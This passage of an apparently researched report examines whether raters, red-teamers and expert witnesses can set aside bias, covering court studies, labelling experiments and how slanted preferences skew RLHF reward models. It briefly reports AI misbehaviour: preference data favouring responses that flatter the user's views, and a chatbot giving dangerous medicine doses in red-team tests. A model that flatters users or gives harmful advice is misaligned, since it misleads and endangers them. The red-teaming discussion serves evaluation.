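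Rose and Diamond think that judges rely on jurors' confidence because of the position judges are in. A judge who removes someone who has firmly promised to be fair implies that the person is lying or doesn't know their own mind, and may later have to defend the decision to an appeal court. If a juror hesitates, the judge can cite the hesitation as a reason. But the study didn't measure how fairly the jurors would have judged, so it shows that judges use confidence, not that confidence is a bad guide.

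Recruiters don't have to justify their decisions to an appeal court, but they may also find it awkward to reject someone who has just given a firm promise. A developer could reduce the influence of an applicant's confidence by having the interviewer record only the applicant's opinions and relevant experience, and letting someone who hasn't met the applicant decide.

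## Are trained professionals and red-teamers better at setting bias aside?

Some judgements about AI systems need specialists. A doctor might compare two answers about a drug interaction, or a biologist might assess how dangerous a model's advice could be. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, expected this need to grow, because judging the risks of a more capable model's outputs takes more knowledge. A developer may be inclined to believe specialists who say they can be impartial, since their professions generally expect objectivity.

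American courts make a similar assumption about judges. A judge who hears a case without a jury often rules that some evidence is inadmissible and then decides the case. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1981 that judges "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore".

### What judges could and couldn't ignore

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this assumption at five judicial conferences. Judges read short cases and decided them anonymously. In each case, only some of the judges saw information that they were legally required to disregard. In most of the cases, the judges who saw it had to rule on whether they could use it before deciding the case. For those cases, the last column of the table covers only the judges who ruled that they could not.

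| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who didn't see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private conversation with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in a rape case | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
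| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

Every item except the last two seems to have swayed the judges, although the evidence that the fraud convictions did so was marginal (p = 0.075). The settlement demands had a smaller effect on the median award than on the average. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

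The case involving a private conversation is the closest parallel to a rater's promise. A consultant claimed that a film studio had agreed to give him a producer credit. Some judges read a transcript in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Two-thirds of them ruled that the conversation was privileged, which meant deciding for themselves that it should not count. They were still only about half as likely to find for the consultant as judges who knew nothing about the conversation. One judge wrote in and ticked an extra option on the questionnaire, "recuse self" (withdraw from the case).

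Differences between the judges who excluded the transcript and those who didn't probably don't explain the result. The judges chose how to rule, so the two groups might have differed. But the consultant wanted the transcript excluded, and judges who agreed with him were presumably no less sympathetic to his case than average.

The judges may also have put a fair result ahead of following the rule, as some mock jurors seem to. Wistrich and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because it is hard to see what idea of justice would lead judges to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. But a judge might reasonably treat a demand as a clue to how badly the plaintiff was hurt, so this explanation is still plausible. The judges' reason makes little difference to a developer, who needs raters to follow the rule whatever they think of it.

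The judges did much better at disregarding the illegal confession, even though it included details that the police had not given the suspect. The difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It could also have missed one with the search, where Wistrich and colleagues calculated that they had an 87% chance of detecting a 30-point effect but only a 57% chance of detecting a 20-point one.

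They suggest several reasons why judges might have resisted these two items. Higher courts are more likely to review such decisions. Judges may also have rules of thumb for common situations, such as an officer who says he smelled drugs, and so need an overall impression less. Or judges who knew about the confession may have demanded stronger proof to compensate. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. If rules of thumb made the difference, a doctor who checks whether an answer gives the correct dose should be less open to bias than one who judges which answer is better overall.

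More experienced judges were not detectably better at ignoring the information. The study had no lay comparison group, so it can't show whether judges do better than jurors, who also struggle to disregard evidence. The researchers also didn't ask the judges beforehand how confident they were, so they couldn't test whether the confident ones did better. But the information clearly influenced judges despite their legal training, so a developer has little reason to expect better from a doctor or lawyer who gives a general assurance of impartiality.

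### Loyalty to the side that pays

A judge normally has no stake in who wins, but many experts work for one side. In American trials, the prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the two often disagree, each favouring the side that hired them. Payment or the working relationship might bias the experts, or lawyers might choose experts who already lean their way.

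Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used a deception to separate these explanations. They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard assessment tools, and 108 returned about three weeks later to score offenders' files for what they thought was a real client. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence, and both groups scored the same offenders. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts earned $100 a file and spent only 15 minutes with the lawyer who had supposedly hired them.

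One tool, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits and requires a good deal of clinical judgement. In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person usually agree to within two points. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, while ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that size, if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

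The other tool, the Static-99R, is a more structured scale that estimates the risk of reoffending. The experts' scores differed in the same direction but by less, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. In 18% to 20% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was higher by more than two standard errors. A structured scale therefore seems to reduce this bias but not necessarily remove it.

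The size of the differences was unrelated to the experts' experience, specialty or attitude towards sex offenders, so a lawyer could not have found an impartial expert by comparing CVs.

Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that experts in follow-up surveys were aware of this kind of loyalty in general but often did not recognize it in themselves. The researchers had sent the experts their own scores to compare with everyone else's. Murrie told Pacific Standard that those in public jobs still thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and that older and younger experts blamed each other.

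Some of these experts may have been right that they were impartial, since an average difference of three points doesn't mean that everyone shifted by three points. But each had worked for only one side, so nobody could know what scores they would have given for the other, and the experts had no good way of knowing whether they were exceptions. An expert who applies to be a rater has no good way of knowing this either.

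### How far does the finding extend?

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. All had passed a short test of their knowledge of such assessments. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then all read the same ambiguous case file.

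Participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Participants also listed the evidence they found most compelling, and those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer (p = 0.047). The two results are similar in strength, so they don't justify concluding that loyalty affects which evidence experts stress but not what they conclude.

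Half of the participants used a structured method that required them to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations of the allegation. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they chose. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same case materials. In one, letters from opposing sides biased people, and asking them to consider evidence for both sides didn't help. In the other, the letters had no effect.

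The letters in the German study stressed evidence that suited the sender, so they may have influenced people partly by drawing attention to certain facts, without creating any loyalty. The lawyer's talk in the American experiment could have done the same. Both explanations matter for AI developers, who brief and pay the experts they hire.

Experts' existing views also affect which jobs they take. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 68% would assess defendants in death penalty cases whether the prosecution, the defence or the court hired them. Another 20% would refuse all such work, 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those who would work for anyone averaged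 3.33, those who would refuse everyone 2.69, and those who would refuse only the prosecution 2.04.

So the psychologists available for these cases supported the death penalty somewhat more than those who stayed away, before any lawyer had chosen among them. Something similar could happen in AI testing. If people who think a company is reckless refuse to work for it, its testers will tend to think better of it, even if the company ignores their opinions when selecting them.

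### Choosing red-teamers

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that the developer can find its faults before release. Bias can affect which faults they look for, how hard they look and how serious they think those faults are. Otzipka and Volbert list several ways an expert can become partisan, including feeling part of the client's team, tunnel vision and financial dependence, and all of these could apply to a red-teamer.

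Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI, up to November 2024, had matched its external red-teamers to the risks of each system. For the language model GPT-4 it prioritized subjects such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased images. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying a team's professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. These criteria help a team notice more kinds of fault, which is a different aim from finding neutral people.

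The paper gives independence as one reason to use outsiders, since they reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". This is partly reasonable, because an outsider's career depends less on a successful launch than an employee's might. But the forensic experts in the American experiment were also outsiders, and a short meeting and a few hundred dollars affected their scores. A red-teamer who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a more lasting reason to please the client.

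However, it isn't obvious what would please a red-teamer's client. A lawyer wants an expert who supports their case, whereas a developer hires red-teamers to find faults. Loyalty might lead red-teamers to exaggerate those faults if they report to a safety team that wants to delay a release, or to play them down if they report to a manager with a launch date. A developer that wants to know which way its testers might lean should therefore consider who receives their reports and who decides whether to hire them again.

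Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers often have research interests or other outside stakes, and that early access to a model could give them an unfair advantage in research or business. They treat this mainly as a question of fairness to competitors, but outside stakes could also affect red-teamers' judgement. Someone building a product on the model would benefit if it were released quickly, and a researcher known for warning about a particular danger might benefit from finding it.

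A recruiter can ask testers, "Do you have a financial interest in this company or a competitor?" The answer is a fact that someone else can often check, unlike a promise to be objective. When a tester discloses an interest, the developer knows which of their judgements need a second opinion, though disclosure doesn't remove the interest's influence.

The developer's choices can also introduce bias. At OpenAI, internal teams generally first decided what to test, since they knew the most about the model, and outside experts could then refine or widen the list. Red-teamers' instructions might describe the model's known limitations, its safeguards and the developer's priorities, which saves time but may also lead testers to look where the developer was already looking. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gave open-ended instructions instead.

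### When a partisan red-teamer is still useful

Suppose Nadia campaigns against AI companies and wants to embarrass one. She reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a children's medicine, and includes her exact question and the reply. Another tester asks the same question 100 times, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 12 times. Nadia's motives don't affect that count, so the developer has a fault to fix whether or not she is impartial.

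OpenAI has turned some red-teamers' findings into repeatable tests, so it no longer has to rely on the person who first noticed the problem. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which red-teamers found would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice. OpenAI then developed evaluations to detect when the model departed from its preset voices.

Partisan testers also do less harm to a search for faults than partisan raters do to training. A slant that many raters share carries over into the reward model, but only one tester has to find a given fault. If a friendly tester has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault and Nadia, searching independently, has a 60% chance, together they have a 68% chance. If the developer averaged their opinions instead, adding the friendly tester would dilute Nadia's contribution.

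Trying to repeat a result is an incomplete check on it. Nadia might have asked a thousand questions and reported the only bad reply, so the developer should ask how many attempts she made. The fault may disappear when the developer updates the model, so a later tester's failure to reproduce it doesn't show that she was wrong. The developer may also have to restrict access to a dangerous finding, so fewer people can check it.

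People can also agree on what a model said and disagree about whether it was a fault. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI had to work out which of the red-teamers' examples its existing policies covered, and sometimes whether to write a new policy. Almost anyone would call a wrong dose a fault. But if Nadia objects to an answer about abortion, a second tester can confirm what the model said, not whether the developer should change it.

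Severity ratings depend much more on the person who gives them. OpenAI asked red-teamers to record a risk level for each finding, such as low, medium or high, and sometimes to note how they had chosen it. A bare choice between low and high leaves a lot to the expert's judgement, as the PCL-R does. The developer could make the rating more like the Static-99R by asking separate questions about how often the fault occurs, who could be harmed and how badly.

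More structured questions may not be enough, because experts can also slant how they describe a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study by Chevalier and colleagues, who found that experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. The experts were not randomly assigned to sides, so their existing attitudes may explain some of the pattern. A red-teamer could similarly describe the 12 dangerous replies in 100 as "frequent" or as "a small minority". The developer should keep the count along with the description.

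A developer can also measure how much its severity ratings depend on who gives them. It could ask people who admire the company and people who distrust it to rate the same 50 reproduced faults. If those who distrust it give ratings a full level higher on average, the developer would know that a single tester's rating is unreliable, but not which group is closer to the truth.

A report of no faults requires the most trust, because its value depends on how hard the tester looked. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault. If the fault exists, a determined tester would find it 80% of the time and a half-hearted one 20% of the time. If the determined tester finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 17%. If the half-hearted one finds nothing, it falls only to about 44%. Both testers might report the same result and sincerely believe they had been thorough.

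The developer can check some of this by asking the tester for a record of everything they tried. It also needs to know which version of the system they tested. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions missing some of their safeguards don't represent the safety of the system people will use. A clean report on one version is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the tester is honest. It would make sense to include testers like Nadia, who would have liked to find something, when the report will be used to reassure the public.

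A list of genuine faults can mislead if everyone who compiled it was looking for the same thing. Suppose the red-teamers all lean left and find 40 cases in which a chatbot treats left-wing views unfairly, but nobody looks for unfairness to right-wing views. The developer corrects the 40 cases and leaves an unknown number of opposite ones. Each correction is justified, but the chatbot could end up more slanted than before. Hiring red-teamers who say they have no politics would not reliably prevent this. The developer would do better to recruit some from each side and have them test the same topics.

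## How are human feedback raters chosen, and do their leanings show in their labels?

OpenAI explained how it chose an early group of raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Some of the requests would be controversial, so OpenAI screened candidates on four criteria to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at recognising harmful answers.

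| Criterion | What candidates did | How OpenAI used the result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive speech | Marked requests and answers that could cause strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff of 75% |
| Ranking answers | Ranked several answers to the same request by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% |
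| Writing answers | Answered sensitive requests that needed nuance | Average score from the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Helped to build a team that covered many areas |

Only the self-assessment relied on the candidates' word. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to find people who could together recognise different kinds of sensitive speech. Candidates were reporting their knowledge, not their impartiality, and someone may know exactly which words insult a religious group and still judge answers about that group unfairly.

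The two agreement tests don't measure impartiality either, because they compare candidates with OpenAI's researchers. A candidate who shared the researchers' leanings would do well on both, and one with different leanings could still pass the ranking test if few of the requests were political. About 7% of the requests OpenAI used to train its reward model had sensitive content. If the ranking test had the same mix, a candidate who agreed with the researchers on 85% of the other comparisons could disagree on every sensitive one and still score 79%.

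OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. Screening therefore didn't produce a more uniform group. Agreement rates don't show whether it produced a fairer one, because raters who all lean the same way also agree with each other more.

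Another of OpenAI's checks has the same limitation. The researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for raters in the group left out. This is good evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of a few people, but a slant shared by all five groups would also have carried over to the group left out.

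OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and most were under 35. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics.

### What developers have disclosed since

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), a review of how this training shapes chatbots, lists other developers' selection methods, including minimum educational qualifications and, for translation work, fluency in both languages. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, on the theory that they would also be better judges of which answers were helpful and harmless. Its researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, less often than OpenAI's did. Another team relied on a "super group" of raters who had shown high agreement with experts.

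The screening methods are mostly tests of skill or agreement, like OpenAI's. Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the review mentions an impartiality question, but contractors recruit many raters and could ask one without it appearing in a developer's paper. It is therefore unclear how common such questions are.

Some preference data comes from people nobody has screened. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses their choices to train future reward models. Because the question asks for users' own preferences, which users choose to answer matters more than whether they are impartial.

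Outsiders also have trouble checking raters' work afterwards. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the possible answers and the label, but don't always identify the rater reliably. When they don't, a researcher can't tell whether a hundred slanted choices came from one partisan or from a hundred people with mild leanings. Researchers have therefore learned more about raters' leanings from studies of related jobs, such as labelling offensive posts or checking facts.

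### Attitudes and offensive posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. The table shows how strongly some of their answers correlated with the average racism rating they gave the five prejudiced posts.

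| Attitude | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 |

Raters' political leaning alone accounts for about 19% of the variation in these ratings, which is roughly the share of variation in mock jurors' verdicts that detailed attitude questions explained. Raters' racist beliefs account for about 33%. The ratings were averaged over five posts, so attitudes would predict any single label less well.

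The strongest correlation also arises partly because the attitude questions and the post ratings measured some of the same beliefs. The questions about racist beliefs measured, among other things, whether people denied that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Someone who agrees with that post will naturally not call it racist. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so a few may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings.

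In a second study designed to resemble ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less racist, and people who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more racist. But Sap and colleagues did not report a significant or nearly significant association with political leaning for these posts. A developer that asked its raters only about their politics might have missed the attitudes that were associated with their ratings.

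The direction of the difference depended on the post. Conservatives were less likely to see prejudice against Black people as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. They also rated swearing more harshly. A developer that compared only raters' average scores could easily miss this, because a rater who is too lenient on one kind of post and too strict on another may have an ordinary average.

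However, Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for their own perceptions of toxicity and didn't impose a definition, so the study doesn't show that raters failed to set their views aside. It does show that raters' attitudes can strongly affect their labels when the instructions allow it. Testing whether instructions can prevent this requires a task in which the rater's own opinion isn't supposed to matter.

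### Labelling statements as neutral

Raters' opinions can affect their labels when the task is to spot biased language. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed asking crowd workers for their opinions on a topic and comparing these with how they labelled statements about it. In their later study, published in 2019, workers had to decide whether a statement was neutral or opinionated. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that workers in that study with strong opinions produced biased labels. They were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

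Ruth, the rater who supports rent control, might make a very similar mistake. She may read "rent control protects families from eviction" as a plain description of the facts, but notice at once that "rent control reduces the supply of housing" takes a side. She could sincerely report that she had marked only the opinionated statements, because she saw no opinion in the first one.

The task also shows why asking raters to flag political content doesn't necessarily keep their political leanings out of their labels. Ruth can only flag a statement if she recognises it as political, and she is worse at this when the statement matches her own views.

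### Politicians' names and a trained model

*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) opens with Altman's remark about being "most nervous" about raters' bias, then follows a slant from people's labels into a trained model. The researchers' own laboratory had built the model to measure emotion in Polish political texts. Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 texts, with five students reading each one. They were told to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it.

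The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians. A name alone expresses no emotion, so a neutral model should give every name about the same score. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. After the researchers adjusted for gender, members of three opposition groups scored about six points higher than members of the ruling right-wing coalition.

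They then removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The gap between the ruling coalition and the main centrist opposition group fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The share of variation in the names' scores explained by party and gender fell from about two-thirds to 42%. Much of the model's slant had therefore come from a small share of the labels.

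It is less clear that the students' politics caused the slant. Removing the texts removed their content as well as the students' labels, and people may have written nastier things about the government. Plisiecki and colleagues argue against this because the average positivity of the texts about each politician didn't explain the model's scores. But those averages came from the same students' labels, so they should also have been slanted if the students had marked down texts about the ruling coalition. Half of the politicians appeared in fewer than nine texts, so the averages were probably too noisy to settle the question.

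The students' stated opinions don't explain the pattern well. Fifteen of them answered two political questions five months later. All agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose, and they divided evenly on whether the government should reduce income differences. The far-right Konfederacja scored about three points higher than the left-wing party, but if progressive social views had driven the slant, the left should have scored best and Konfederacja worst. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the students may have disliked the government more than any ideology.

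If so, a developer that screened these students with standard questions about economic and social views would have asked about the wrong leaning. It would have done better to ask what they thought of the government, or to show different students the same text with different politicians' names.

Earlier research by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, which Plisiecki and colleagues cite, comes closer to that comparison. It looked at people who label political texts for social scientists. These coders were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party. The effect comes from what coders expect parties to say, which may have nothing to do with their own politics. It is still a bias if the instructions ask only about the sentence, and a coder with no political leaning could have it.

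### Judging facts

Fact-checking has the advantage that researchers can compare raters' labels with a professional verdict. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws, La Barbera and colleagues explored an existing dataset for signs of bias, then preregistered seven hypotheses and tested them on 302 new workers in the United States. The workers judged the truth of statements by American and Australian politicians, drawn from a set of 180 that professional fact-checkers had already assessed.

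The researchers converted both sets of judgements to a three-point scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). On average, the workers rated statements 0.33 points too high. They overrated a statement more if they liked the person who had made it (a correlation of 0.25) and underrated it if they disliked that person. These feelings account for only about 6% of the variation in the workers' errors, but a model trained on their labels could learn to overrate statements by popular politicians.

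The cause could partly run the other way. Workers rated how much they liked the speaker in the same task, and judging a statement true may make someone like the speaker more. To rule this out, the researchers could have asked about the speakers beforehand or shown some workers the statements without names.

Draws and colleagues found no significant evidence that workers' errors depended on the combination of their own party and the speaker's (p = 0.112). They cite an earlier study by La Barbera and colleagues, which found that workers' political background was the main source of bias in this kind of task. Draws and colleagues had also seen a slight tendency in their own exploratory data for workers, especially Republicans, to overrate statements from their own side.

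The result may be weak partly because a third of the statements came from Australian politics, and few American workers are likely to have strong feelings about the Australian Liberal and Labor parties. Party also only roughly predicts whether someone supports a particular statement, since a Democrat may dislike a Democratic senator or agree with a Republican about one tax. The result is therefore weak evidence that raters can ignore party, but it suggests that its effect isn't always large.

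Workers in the exploratory data tended to overrate all statements. They were a little less generous to the opposing party, and this political suspicion brought their labels on its statements closer to the fact-checkers' verdicts. A developer that measured only accuracy might have concluded that these workers were better at judging the other side fairly.

### Confidence and error

Draws and colleagues also asked workers how confident they were in their judgements. More confident workers made larger errors on average, with a correlation of 0.20 between confidence and error. This is probably the closest these labelling studies come to testing whether raters assess themselves accurately. If the developer in the earlier example kept the most confident 50 of its 100 applicants and this correlation held, about 36% of them would be unacceptable, compared with 30% of a random selection.

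But the confident workers may have had a habit of agreeing with statements, rather than too much faith in their own judgement. They rated both the truth of statements and their own confidence on scales from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so a worker who tends to agree with everything would rate too many statements as true and also report high confidence. Only 27% of the workers were Republicans, but 53% agreed with building a wall on the US southern border, which fits such a habit.

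Errors also don't necessarily show bias, because someone who knows little about Australian politics will make mistakes without favouring either side. And the workers were rating their confidence in specific answers, while an applicant who promises to be impartial is predicting how they will generally handle work they haven't seen. The result is a reason not to treat confidence as a qualification, but it doesn't show that applicants who claim to be fair are more biased than those who admit doubts.

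### A large study that found no clear difference

In *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) collected labels from 3,926 Dutch newspaper subscribers, who rated how biased they found articles in their newspaper. Just under half of the subscribers placed themselves on the political left, a third in the middle and about a fifth on the right.

The researchers suspected that readers' politics would affect their ratings, so they compared how often each political group chose each option. They saw no significant difference, apart from some unusual answers from the very few people who called themselves extreme right, and used the ratings without correcting them. They don't report a formal statistical test.

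Their comparison could easily have missed a strong partisan bias, because it pooled all the articles. In a set of 50 articles that favour the left and 50 that favour the right, readers on each side might call 10% of the articles favouring their own side biased and 40% of those favouring the other. Both groups would then call 25 of the 100 articles biased, even though they disagreed about which ones.

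The readers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored 0.14, and removing unreliable readers and unsuitable articles raised this only to 0.18. Yeh and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the survey, which gave readers little explanation of what counted as biased. Readers also chose which articles to rate, so people with different politics may have rated different articles.

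The subscribers may well have been fairly even-handed. Professional editors had already reviewed the articles, and more than half of the ratings were "non-partisan", so readers often had little to react to. But to establish this, the researchers would need to compare how left-wing and right-wing readers rated the same articles, and check whether the difference depended on which side the article favoured.

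### From a leaning to a reward

None of these studies used the comparisons between chatbot answers that developers collect for RLHF. However, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the views of the user who made the request. This is a slant towards flattering the user, not towards the rater's own politics, but it shows that something other than quality can affect the preferences that developers train on.

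It is fairly easy to calculate what a political slant would do to a reward model. Suppose that a rater sees two equally good answers about rent control, one sympathetic to the policy and one critical. In the pool of raters, 60% lean towards the policy and choose the sympathetic answer 70% of the time. The other 40% choose evenly. The sympathetic answer's share of the choices is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

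In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

r(sympathetic) − r(critical) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

The answers are equally good, so the correct difference is zero. More comparisons from the same pool would leave the estimate at 0.49 and only shrink its margin of error, from about 0.40 with 100 comparisons to about 0.04 with 10,000. Adding an equal number of raters who leaned the other way would cancel the slant, which is one argument for a balanced panel.

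The slant spreads to other answers only if the reward model learns what the favoured answers have in common, which may not take much data. Sensitive requests made up 7% of the training set for InstructGPT's reward model, but that was still about 2,300 requests. The Polish emotion model acquired much of its slant from an even smaller share of its training texts.

OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers per request, and the company trained the reward model on every possible pair, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 comparisons. If Ruth moves a sympathetic answer from fifth place to first, she changes the result of four comparisons with a single decision. A dataset can therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than its number of comparisons suggests.

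The usual accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because it counts the raters' choices as the right answers. On these rent control comparisons, a reward model that had learned the slant would match the raters' choices 62% of the time, while a fair one that favored neither answer would match them 50% of the time. A developer that selected reward models by accuracy would prefer the slanted one.

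How much the last stage of training enlarges the slant depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. In OpenAI's InstructGPT objective, β sets the strength of that penalty. If we ignore other parts of the training, the optimal solution multiplies the original odds of giving one answer instead of another by e^(difference in reward / β).

If the original model gave the sympathetic and critical answers equally often and β were 1, the trained model would give the sympathetic one 62% of the time, matching the raters. That share would rise to about 73% if β were 0.5, and to about 99% if β were 0.1. In the last case the critical answer would almost disappear, even though 38% of the raters' choices had favoured it. Training may stop well short of this solution, but a mild slant in the labels doesn't guarantee a mild one in the chatbot.

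These figures depend on an invented assumption, that 60% of raters choose the favoured answer 70% of the time. The true slant would vary with the subject and the instructions, and on many subjects there may be none. If the same 60% chose the favoured answer only 55% of the time, it would win 53% of comparisons and the difference in reward would be about 0.12. With β at 0.1, the trained model would still give that answer about 77% of the time.

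### Could raters' judgement change on the job?

Leanings such as political views are fairly stable, so a developer could try to measure them before hiring someone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions might also bias raters. Someone who spends weeks reading distressing material could begin to prefer different answers, perhaps warmer or more reassuring ones. If many raters worked under the same conditions, they might develop the same slant.

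This is a hypothesis, and the paper offers a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence about strain among such workers comes from people who label harmful content or moderate websites, not from people who compare chatbot answers. The two workforces may overlap, since contractors could move people between these jobs.

If the hypothesis is right, an impartiality question at the job interview has a further weakness. Even an honest, self-aware applicant might correctly predict that they would be fair that week but be wrong about the following month, because they had not yet experienced the conditions they would be working under. The developer would have to repeat its measurements during the work, and could check for changes by giving raters some of the same comparisons again.

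### Comparing raters' promises with their labels

These labelling studies compared labels with people's attitudes, party membership, opinions on a topic or confidence in particular answers. None asked people whether they could be impartial and then checked whether those who said yes produced fairer labels. The case against relying on raters' promises therefore rests mainly on inference from jurors, judges and forensic experts. The labelling studies support one step in that inference, that leanings can affect labels even when the instructions ask people to judge only the text. They don't show whether raters are aware of this effect.

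Raters might know themselves better than jurors do. They judge hundreds of items, often receive feedback, and may have done similar work before, so an experienced rater could have learned that they are too harsh on a certain kind of answer. But feedback usually measures agreement with colleagues or researchers, so a rater couldn't learn from it about a leaning that everyone shared.

A developer could test this directly at modest cost. It could ask all applicants how confident they are, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they can set their politics aside, and make its hiring decisions without looking at the answers. Once the raters had rated enough matched pairs, it could compare how much each one favoured their own side with how confident they had said they were.

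With about 200 raters, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between raters' answers about their impartiality and their measured bias. It would need roughly twice as many if each person rated so few pairs that half of the measured variation in bias was noise. A yes-or-no question would make a relationship much harder to detect. If only 5% of applicants said no, the developer would need about 1,000 raters to detect even a moderate difference in bias between the two groups (0.4 standard deviations), because only 50 would have said no.

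## Do AI models' descriptions of their own neutrality match their behaviour?

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do. A developer with thousands of answers to compare can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. The developer could screen candidate judges much as it might screen human applicants, by asking each model whether it can compare political answers without favouring a side.

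A model's account of itself is much easier to check than a person's, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thirty times in separate conversations, then give it hundreds of tasks the same afternoon. Several researchers have compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, although most of them asked about traits such as caution or altruism rather than bias.

### Why a model's account might not be about the model

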